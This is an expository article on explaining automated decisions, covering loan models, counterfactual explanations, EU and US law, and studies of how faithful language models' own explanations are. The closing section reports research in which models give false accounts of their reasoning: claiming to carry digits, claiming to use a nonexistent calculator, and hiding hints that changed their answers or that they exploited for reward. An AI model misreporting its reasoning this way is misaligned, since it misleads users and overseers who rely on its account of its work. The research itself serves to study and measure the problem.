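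A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases. *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, takes this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The refused applicant differs from one who got the loan only in her lower income, so the answer can leave out her savings, even though they raised her score.

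People also expect the explainer to select one or two causes, and the best choice depends on what the listener already knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about either George's character or the circumstances of the fight. The participants tended to pick causes they thought their partner didn't know about.

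Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized this idea. They represent the listener's knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible, and define an explanation as facts that rule out enough of them for her to identify the cause. Two true explanations of the same decision can therefore have no content in common. An applicant who knows the bank's rule but not what the bank recorded about her needs to hear that it recorded her income as low, while one who has seen her file but doesn't know the rule needs to hear the rule.

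Irrelevant details can lead people to give less weight to relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades after telling them that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when participants learned that the details had been picked at random. People normally assume that a speaker mentions something because it matters, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. An explanation that lists every feature can therefore make the decisive one seem less important.

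One experiment in Miller's review suggests that following the advice to select causes does not always help the listener. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether what they said was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best understanding of the recommender, though they took more effort. People liked the sound but incomplete ones least and asked for more clarification. Completeness helped understanding more than soundness did, but complete explanations with errors reduced trust.

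Miller also found that people are dissatisfied with statistics unless they are also given a cause. This makes it hard to satisfy people with explanations of trained models, whose only basis for an output may be a statistical pattern. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". If a bank answers the second question by describing how low incomes lead to missed payments, the applicant may be satisfied without learning anything about the model.

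Most of the experiments in Miller's review are about people explaining human behaviour or everyday events. He expects their findings to apply to AI because people attribute human-like traits to machines. That is a reasonable guess about what makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't cover whether the explanation is faithful to the mechanism.

### Official guidance on audiences

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. One part of it, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, divides explanations into six types. For the refused loan, they might cover the following:

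| Type | What the bank could tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | She lacked the high income that the model requires |
| Responsibility | Who runs the model, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | What the bank entered about her, and which records it used for training |
| Fairness | How the bank checks for bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants |
| Safety and performance | How accurate the model is, and how the bank tests it |
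| Impact | How the bank monitors the effects of its decisions on people |

Each type can cover the process (how the organisation designed and ran the system) and the outcome (what happened in this case). The ICO advises organisations to choose among the types according to the decision and the audience. It distinguishes between staff who have to pass the explanation on, people affected by the decision, and auditors, and it pays particular attention to children and vulnerable groups.

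Most of the table is about the bank's conduct. Only the rationale has to describe how the model got from this applicant's details to a refusal, so a bank could give her plenty of true information without answering her question. For the rationale, the ICO suggests that organisations ask whether their explanation tools give "meaningful and accurate information" about the system's logic.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats understandability and accuracy as separate requirements in its four principles of explainable AI, published in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, and the explanations should correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output. An explanation that its audience understands therefore still falls short if it is inaccurate. The fourth principle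 is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

The British guidance may soon change. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* carries a notice that it is under review because of a 2025 data law. It has never been a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*. In March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code on AI. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), the draft requires information about the particular decision, so repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. The draft also warns against "overly-technical or complex explanations", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making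 Guidance* (2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September 2026. In mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's AI guidance as forthcoming.

### Selection and distortion

Here are three explanations of the loan model's refusal:

- **For the applicant:** "You would have got the loan if you had had a high income as well as your high savings."
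- **For the loan officer:** "Her file lists high savings but not a high income. If the income entry is wrong, correcting it will reverse the refusal."
- **For the auditor:** "The score is 2 × income + 2 × savings − 3, and we approve scores above zero, so only people with both features get a loan."

The applicant's version omits the formula, the officer's omits the general rule, and the auditor's omits the applicant. Now suppose the bank sends her a friendlier letter:

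- **Also for the applicant:** "Your strong savings nearly made up for your income, and saving a little more could get you the loan."

This letter is well written and encouraging, but it is false. The bank records savings only as yes or no, and hers are already a yes, so saving more can't raise her score. Without a high income, her score can't rise above −1. The mistake is easy to make because her savings did raise her score. Feature attribution would therefore give them a positive value, and a clerk or a language model asked to put the attributions into plain English could produce this letter.

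An explanation may leave out whatever the listener doesn't need, but it must not imply behaviour the model lacks. The bank can test each version by writing down what it would lead a reader to expect for particular applications, then running those applications through the model. The applicant's first explanation correctly implies that someone with both features gets the loan. The friendlier letter implies that someone without a high income can get it by saving more, but no such application succeeds.

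Working out what an explanation implies is the hard part, because listeners infer more than it states. Suppose the bank had written only, "With a high income, you would have got the loan." That is true, but she might conclude that a high income is enough. If she then took a better-paid job in another city and spent her savings on the move, the model would refuse her again. The words "as well as your high savings" prevent this misunderstanding.

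Martens and colleagues give an example of an explanation that misleads by omission. A bank tells a woman that she would have got her loan if she had had an income above $3,000, spent ten more years in her job and asked for $100,000 less. It deliberately doesn't tell her that the model would have approved her if she had been a man. The explanation fails the test because, although everything in it is true, she will assume that the bank has told her what mattered and conclude that her gender made no difference.

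It is better to ask readers what they infer than to guess. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven, who argued that people show understanding by answering new questions, since anyone can repeat what they have just heard. A bank could show an explanation to one group and nothing to another, then ask both to predict the model's decisions for all four kinds of applicant. If a wrong prediction is more common in the group that read the explanation, the explanation probably misled them.

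This test covers only the model's behaviour, so the auditor's formula would pass it even if the bank ran the program that checks income first.

### An explanation designed to win trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to make people trust a bad model. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, with 37 features for each defendant. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier spells in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

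The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the defendant's jail and court history. They made it from readable if-then rules so they could show the model itself to some of the students. For the others, they generated explanations, also made of if-then rules, that gave almost the same predictions as the model. Their software could exclude chosen features from these explanations and favour others.

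In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Same prediction as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, and jail and court history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
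| Rules with jail and court history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be chance. The jump from 10% to 70% is less likely to be chance, and the students' reasons also centred on whether race and gender appeared. They trusted the model despite a warning that the explanations described only correlations.

Rules without race can match a model that uses race because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for an extreme case. Suppose two features are always equal, the model checks whether the second is at least zero, and the explanation checks the first. The explanation matches every prediction the model makes but uses the wrong feature. Detecting the error requires changing one feature without the other, for instance by submitting the same defendant twice with only race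 changed. The explanation implies that the result will never change, but for some defendants it does.

The rules in the second row of the table also describe the model wrongly, because they include jail and court history, which the model does not use. The students still made the right decision about trusting the model, since they could see race and gender in the rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading only if it leads people to the wrong decision about trust, so this one is not misleading by their definition. It still fails the test of implied behaviour, and would mislead a defence lawyer who wanted to know whether a client's clean record had affected the prediction.

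The software in this experiment needed only two instructions to hide race: include what the audience approves of, and exclude what the audience objects to. A company that kept whichever explanations its customers found most convincing could end up hiding race too, without intending to. Miller suggests that when the goal is trust, designers should consider making simplicity, generality and coherence at least as important as how likely an explanation is to be right, which is risky when the model may not deserve trust.

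Letting listeners ask questions may offer some protection, because they can choose the comparison and ask about a feature that the explainer would have left out. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but letting listeners ask questions fits Miller's view of explanation as conversation.

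### Telling users about the training data

In the bail experiment, trust rose although the model stayed the same. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) looked at whether trust falls when an explanation reveals a problem. Their explanations describe a system's training data to ordinary users in question-and-answer form, under headings such as how the data was collected, which groups it includes and what problems it has.

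The researchers first showed a prototype to 17 people and revised it based on their reactions. They added detail to many answers and removed three items that people understood but rated as not very useful: who had created the data set, who had funded it, and who maintained it. This selection makes sense for users, but an auditor looking for conflicts of interest might start with the funding.

In the main study, 27 people read about four imaginary systems. For two of them, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions, the explanations showed small samples, unbalanced groups and known problems. For the other two, one that assessed university applicants and one that recognised speakers, the data looked fairly balanced. On a scale from 6 to 42, median trust was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with problems. On a scale from 4 to 28, perceived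 fairness was 22.5 and 17.5 respectively. Both differences were statistically significant.

The same explanations seemed to work for people with very different backgrounds, so designers who simplify them for the public may be underestimating what people can understand. Anik and Bunt found no significant differences between machine learning experts, other technical people and beginners, though each group had only eight to ten members. Four of the nine experts thought people without their training would struggle, but the only non-expert who reported difficulty said it was because English was not their first language.

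The study has no group that saw the systems without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations raise or lower trust overall. The two kinds of system also differed in purpose, and people may distrust a machine that recommends bail decisions regardless of its data. The results come from questionnaires and interviews about systems that participants never used. Still, 22 of the 27 said their trust depended on what the explanations contained. The other five trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation, and an organisation could exploit that reaction by giving any explanation at all.

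These explanations also left readers to work out the model's behaviour for themselves. One expert saw that most of the university applicants in the data were from Canada and concluded that the model would favour Canadians. It might, but a model trained mostly on Canadians could also ignore nationality, or be less accurate for everyone else without favouring anyone. Three of the experts said they couldn't judge fairness without knowing which factors the system used in its decisions.

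In the first study, a participant who had built machine learning systems suggested dropping the list of known problems, because people would complain about the data whether or not the system was fair. In the main study, 16 of the 27 participants said this information affected their confidence. Without it, they would have had less reason to distrust the two systems with bad data.

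## Explanations for people who want to contest a decision

An applicant who distrusts a lender's refusal still has to give the lender a reason to change it. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a lender tells an applicant that she has an "insufficient credit history". She understands the explanation, but she can't check whether it is true or whether the lender treated similar applicants the same way.

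When a bank refuses an applicant, what she needs to know depends on what she wants to do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contesting, which means demanding that someone review or reverse the decision already made. An applicant who wants recourse accepts the refusal and asks how to qualify, while one who contests it thinks the bank made a mistake. The bank may not want her to find the mistake, because it can lose trust or become liable if the mistake is exposed.

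### The nearest successful application

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 for both purposes. In their version, the explanation is the nearest input with a different outcome:

choose x′ to minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Here x is her application and x′ is an altered copy. If the nearest approved copy differs from her application only in income, the bank can tell her, "You would have got the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher."

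They offered this as a way to explain a decision without examining the model's internals. A program can search for x′ by submitting altered applications and recording the decisions, so the method works for any model, takes little computation and doesn't require the bank to publish the model's parameters. The applicant needs no training in statistics to understand the result.

The bank still has to decide what "nearest" means. Suppose it would have approved an applicant if she had earned $8,000 more or had $10,000 more in her account. The income change is smaller in dollars. But if incomes typically vary by $20,000 among applicants and balances by $40,000, the income change is 0.4 of the usual variation and the balance change is only 0.25, so the balance change is nearer. Wachter and her co-authors recommended scaling each feature this way. Neither measure shows which change would be easier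 for this applicant to make.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, a right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. When a decision is fully automated and has serious effects, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that an agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

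Courts disagreed about what explaining the "logic" of a decision meant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a Dutch appeal ruling that required a company to disclose only how much each factor weighs across all cases. In the SCHUFA case, the court's adviser thought that people should also get the reasons for their own result.

The CJEU addressed the question in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good.

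*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reports that the company must explain to the woman it assessed the procedure and principles it applied in practice. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

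The GDPR therefore entitles people to a usable and accurate account of what the company did with their data, but not to the mechanism. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, so a bare list of factors might not be enough.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also applies to consumer loans, and it required member states to apply their new national rules from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. Like the GDPR right, this is a right to an explanation the consumer can use, but it covers more cases because the assessment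 only has to involve automated processing of personal data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This comes closer to requiring organisations to disclose the factors behind a decision and explain how they used the system. The article covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but only where no other EU law provides the right, so Górski concludes that it leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive.

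The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) report in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that an amendment has since postponed the technical requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include the supplier's duty to make a system's output interpretable for the organisation that uses it. Article 86 is not one of the postponed requirements, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it is uncertain how much a rejected job applicant can demand under it in December 2026.

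In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons for the refusal in an adverse-action notice. Under the official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation, the lender must give its actual principal reasons, even if the applicant can't see why they matter, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The duty remains in force and comes from the statute, so it doesn't depend on the guidance on complex algorithms that the federal consumer finance regulator issued in 2022 and 2023.

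### A true explanation that fails the applicant

A counterfactual can meet the court's standard and still mislead the applicant. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year so that she can apply again at 34.

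Her plan assumes that more money never hurts an application and that being two years older makes no difference. Whether she is right depends on the bank's model. Here are three models it might use:

- **Balance only:** approve anyone with at least $14,000.
- **Balance and income:** the same, but require $20,000 from anyone earning more than $52,000.
- **Balance and age:** the same as the first, but require $20,000 from anyone aged 33 or over.

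| Application | Balance only | Balance and income | Balance and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 32, income $50,000, balance $4,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Age 32, income $50,000, balance $14,000 | approve | approve | approve |
| Age 34, income $55,000, balance $14,000 | approve | refuse | refuse |

The explanation is true of all three models, because each would have approved her with $14,000 and no other change. But she can't make only that change. The second model would reject her because of the higher income that let her save. Under the third, she is too old for the lower threshold after two years of saving. The second and third models are both plausible, because a training algorithm could have learned either from past borrowers who had saved little for their income or age and then defaulted.

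Huang and Grote trace part of this problem to counterfactuals treating features as independent, although income affects savings. They cite a proposal by Karimi and colleagues to recommend actions instead of altered inputs, using a causal model of how one change leads to others. That would account for the higher income, but the bank would need to know how its applicants' finances work as well as how its own model does.

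Günther and colleagues propose that the bank attach an explanation card that states in plain language what the applicant can and cannot conclude. For the model that uses balance and age, the card could read, "This advice holds until you turn 33. After that, you will need $20,000." For the model that uses balance and income, it would state that the advice holds only while she earns no more than $52,000.

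To write such a card, the bank has to find a region in which the card's advice holds. A counterfactual is stable if each of its features lies within a range, and the model approves every application whose features all fall within those ranges. The team proves that a stable counterfactual is informative in the sense of its earlier theorem, even for complex models. A guarantee that more savings never hurt is not enough, because it covers only people who match the applicant on everything else. The region can be too small to be useful, so the card must report its size.

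The team's example uses German credit data. An applicant without savings gets a card with advice to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. The card also includes a warning that this advice holds only as long as he does not open a checking account, a condition he would be unlikely to guess. His housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might.

The model behind that card is a decision tree, so the bank can read the limits of the region from the thresholds on the path to an approval. The bank could not do this with a neural network, and the team does not build a counterfactual card for one. The team also leaves for later work whether cards reduce misunderstandings among real users. A card describes the current model, which the bank may have replaced by the time the applicant turns 34.

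### When the bank chooses the explanation

An explanation card also depends on the bank being willing to write it honestly. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that most research on explanations assumes cooperation, as when engineers debug their own model. But in a loan dispute, the bank supplies the explanation and wants its decision to stand.

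According to Bordt and colleagues, a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among several defensible explanations without lying. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the data used for comparison with the applicant, and even the exact shape of the model, as long as accuracy stays high. In one test, the team explained one prediction for one person in several ways. SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while a counterfactual method gave the largest score to the ninth. Unlike the scores that Slack and colleagues deliberately manipulated, these differences require no special effort, and an outsider would find them hard to challenge.

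Bordt and colleagues call such explanations "pointless or even harmful" in a dispute. They recommend testing the decisions directly. They also think anyone unwilling to give the bank this much discretion should insist on a model that people can read.

Their argument works better against feature scores than against counterfactuals. Two conflicting sets of scores may both be correct by their own definitions, but one query to the model can show whether a counterfactual is true. The bank still decides which true counterfactual to send, though. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. An employer that tells him only about the experience gives him useful advice but conceals his best ground for a complaint.

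The "nearest" rule does not prevent this, since the extra year of experience may well be nearer. Recourse also requires features that a person can change, while discrimination usually concerns features that they can't, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Testing each protected feature separately is not enough either. A model might reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. With ten such features, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

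Huang and Grote suggest letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. They discuss Kyle Behm, whose rejection for service jobs after a personality test led to a discrimination lawsuit. He knew he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised it mattered to the test, and a caseworker could have suggested asking about his score. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private information about others. This proposal is similar to the advice of Bordt and colleagues, since an applicant who can test the decision herself depends less on the bank's explanation.

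### What would show that the decision was wrong

Even an honest counterfactual may not show that a refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the bank's own policy. Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. Let p(x) be the true chance for people with features x. The policy and the actual decision are then:

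policy: approve if p(x) > 0.8

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.8

Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the bank has recorded about the applicant. The decision can depart from the policy because the estimate or the record is wrong.

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with $13,900 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She objects that two people who differ by $100 should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the person with $14,000. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near her. A surprising LIME score shows even less. If asking for a larger loan seems to raise her chances, some estimate nearby is off, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Most models have errors somewhere, so the bank can admit that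 its model does too and still refuse her.

They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on her own case.

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. The bank could train 100 models in the same way and find that 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her.
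- **Wrong records.** If she can see what the bank has recorded and run the model on the corrected values, she can show that the error changed the result.
- **Evidence that the model does not consider.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating can produce drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes.

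Applicants have the strongest case against a refusal when their records are wrong, because the bank can't defend its decision without rejecting either its own model or the corrected facts. Huang and Grote agree that showing people their records is better than hoping a counterfactual will expose an error. They give the example of Aisha, a mortgage applicant whose bank has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would help her only if it happened to mention that ratio.

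Disagreement among models seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. The 30% figure is a minimum error rate for models trained this way, and it doesn't show that the refusal was one of the errors. New evidence is also hard to use because the bank has no model that includes it, so the matter ends in negotiation.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside ethical objections, including discrimination, and ask only whether the bank has followed its own policy. A model that uses race might predict repayment accurately and pass that test. If an applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she were white, Huang and Grote consider that enough for her to demand a review. She does not need to show that the prediction was wrong. So a counterfactual can support a complaint that a decision was made for a forbidden reason, even though it is weak evidence that the prediction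 was inaccurate.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The regulation lets them contest automated decisions and express their point of view, and under its preamble, organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The ruling in CK's case did not go that far. The researchers concede that training many models and answering people's questions would be expensive and could reveal business secrets, but they reply that an organisation that can't support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

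### Asking for a justification instead

Górski thinks the applicant should ask for a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is acceptable, rather than a technical explanation, which describes how it came about. Judges aren't expected to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but they have to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. Górski wants banks to do the same. In his view, a bank can't simply point to a credit score, just as a court can't simply point to an expert's opinion.

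This gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people using relevant and accurate information about their finances. If the bank says it refused her because of her friends on a social network, she can object that it had no right to consider them, even if they improved the model's predictions. A SHAP score for the same feature would show her only that it had influenced the result. Górski therefore reads the right to an explanation in EU law as including a right to a justification. The wording of Article 18(8) allows this reading, but it mentions the "logic" of the processing and does not expressly require the lender to justify the result.

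A convincing justification can be misleading if the model made the decision on other grounds. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, explanations that cited acceptable reasons led people to trust a model that used race and gender. A bank could likewise justify refusing an applicant by citing her low savings when the model had relied on her postcode. Human judges can do this too, as Górski acknowledges, but a higher court can at least examine whether the stated reasons support the ruling. If the model would have refused the applicant even with high savings, her low savings did not decide her case, and only testing the model can show this.

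A justification needs to be supported by evidence from the model. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that organisations keep a record of how each decision was reached and why it should stand, including the inputs, the rule and the authority for applying it. Nobody can contest a rule or an input that the organisation never recorded. The record does not itself create a right to contest the decision or a procedure for doing so. *Beyond Explanation* likewise lists a forum, clear standards and effective remedies as separate requirements.

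Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justification from the applicant's file and the output of explanation tools. He adds that language models sometimes present false information as fact, so he would pair them with logical rules that encode experts' knowledge of the scoring system. Without such a check, the applicant would have to contest both the model that refused her loan and the separate model that wrote the justification.

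## Explanations a language model writes about itself

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer ask it. They get a fluent reply within seconds, without needing the training records or the model's internals. The language model generates this reply the same way it generated the answer, one token at a time, computing each token from the text so far. The question about its reasons is part of the text it continues.

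### Before the answer and after it

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The bank can tell the model to write its reasoning before its decision, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, or ask it to justify the decision afterwards.

Reasoning written before the decision can help cause it, because the model takes the reasoning as input when it writes the decision. The reasoning is faithful if the decision depended on the stated reasons in the way the text implies, and on nothing decisive that the text leaves out. The bank can partly test this by editing the text. If the reasoning includes "Her income is too low" and the model still refuses her after the bank changes this to "Her income is high enough", the original sentence did not decide the case.

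A justification written after a decision can't have caused it, so editing the justification doesn't test whether it is faithful. It is faithful only if it correctly describes the computation that produced the decision. A language model can in principle give such a description, because its later computation can use internal results from earlier tokens. But ordinary training doesn't check the justification against those results.

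### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such justification with the model's internals. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They traced which internal components influenced which others as the model added 36 and 59 to get 95.

The model used two paths at the same time. In the path that estimated the sum's rough size, components for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a component for a sum near 92. In the path that found the last digit, components for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated one for a sum ending in 5, much as a person recalls a memorised table of one-digit sums. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

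The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it had got there. The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found that the model had used the same components as before. Adding the ones roughly matches the last-digit path, but no component corresponds to carrying the 1, and the model didn't mention its estimate of the sum's rough size.

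Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned to add and how it learned to explain addition. Training adjusted the model's parameters until the sums came out right, regardless of the internal method. The model learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, in which people describe carrying the one. A model that really did carry the one would probably have given the same reply, so the reply isn't evidence of which method it used. It isn't evidence of deceit either, because imitation could produce the reply even if the model had no true account to withhold.

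The tracing method works on a simplified copy of the model, gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and can miss parts of the computation. The team therefore also intervened on the original model. The component for "6 plus 9" is also active when the model predicts the year in some academic citations. One such citation is to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, so the correct year is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the team replaced that component with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence for the last-digit path. The claim that the model never carries is less secure, because it depends on the tracing having missed nothing important.

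Reasoning that comes before the answer can mislead in a similar way, though it doesn't always. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the trace shows that it really did compute the square root of 64. In another, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. The user said that he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which it got by dividing 4 by 5.

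Suppressing the components for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When the team changed the number the user suggested, the model's reasoning ended at the new number, but the square root stayed at 8. When the cosine problem included no suggestion, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it did not have one.

The 0.8 helped cause the final answer, because the model read it before multiplying by 5, but a reader would assume the model had calculated it as a cosine. A written step can therefore help cause the answer and still misrepresent how the model produced that step, since the reader can't see the computation behind any step.

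### Hints that change the answer

Tracing a model's internals is slow, so most studies compare only its inputs and outputs. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added cues to the prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the written explanations didn't mention the cues.

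In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to apply the design to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned using it only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates modestly and then stopped helping. In another experiment, training made models exploit hints more often to earn rewards, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

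The only deliberate difference between the two prompts is the hint. If adding the hint changes the answer, it is a cause of that answer, and reasoning that never mentions it omits a cause. The reasons given in the text may have contributed as well, so they aren't necessarily false. Some changes of answer may also be coincidences, since a model that is unsure between two options can switch after almost any change to the prompt.

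Young ran a larger version with 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. He used 300 questions from a test of academic subjects and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems, and always hinted at a wrong answer. Across five kinds of verbal hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. He then had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, check whether the models' reasoning in these cases mentioned relying on the hint.

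| What the hint told the model | Switches where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

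The models differed as much as the hints did. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models weren't consistently better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second judging procedure, which searched for keywords and used three other models for unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and 98.9% instead of 68.3% for one model. These percentages aren't fixed properties of the models, but every model left out some hints that had changed its answer.

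Many users see only the final answer and its short justification, which mention the hint much less often than the reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where 12 such models switched their answers. In 55.4% of them only the reasoning mentioned the hint, in 0.5% only the answer did, and in 11.8% neither did. Reading the reasoning, if the provider shows it, is therefore a better way to find out what influenced an answer than asking for a justification.

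### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish an unfaithful text from an incomplete one. A model's computation runs through many components at once, so any short account in words has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, where at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test in every setting. They then checked whether the texts that failed had affected the answers.

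One test replaced the whole text with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, the text had contributed to the original one. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed texts in many settings, and for 60% in the best setting.

Another test separates two routes by which a hint can work. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer:

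direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

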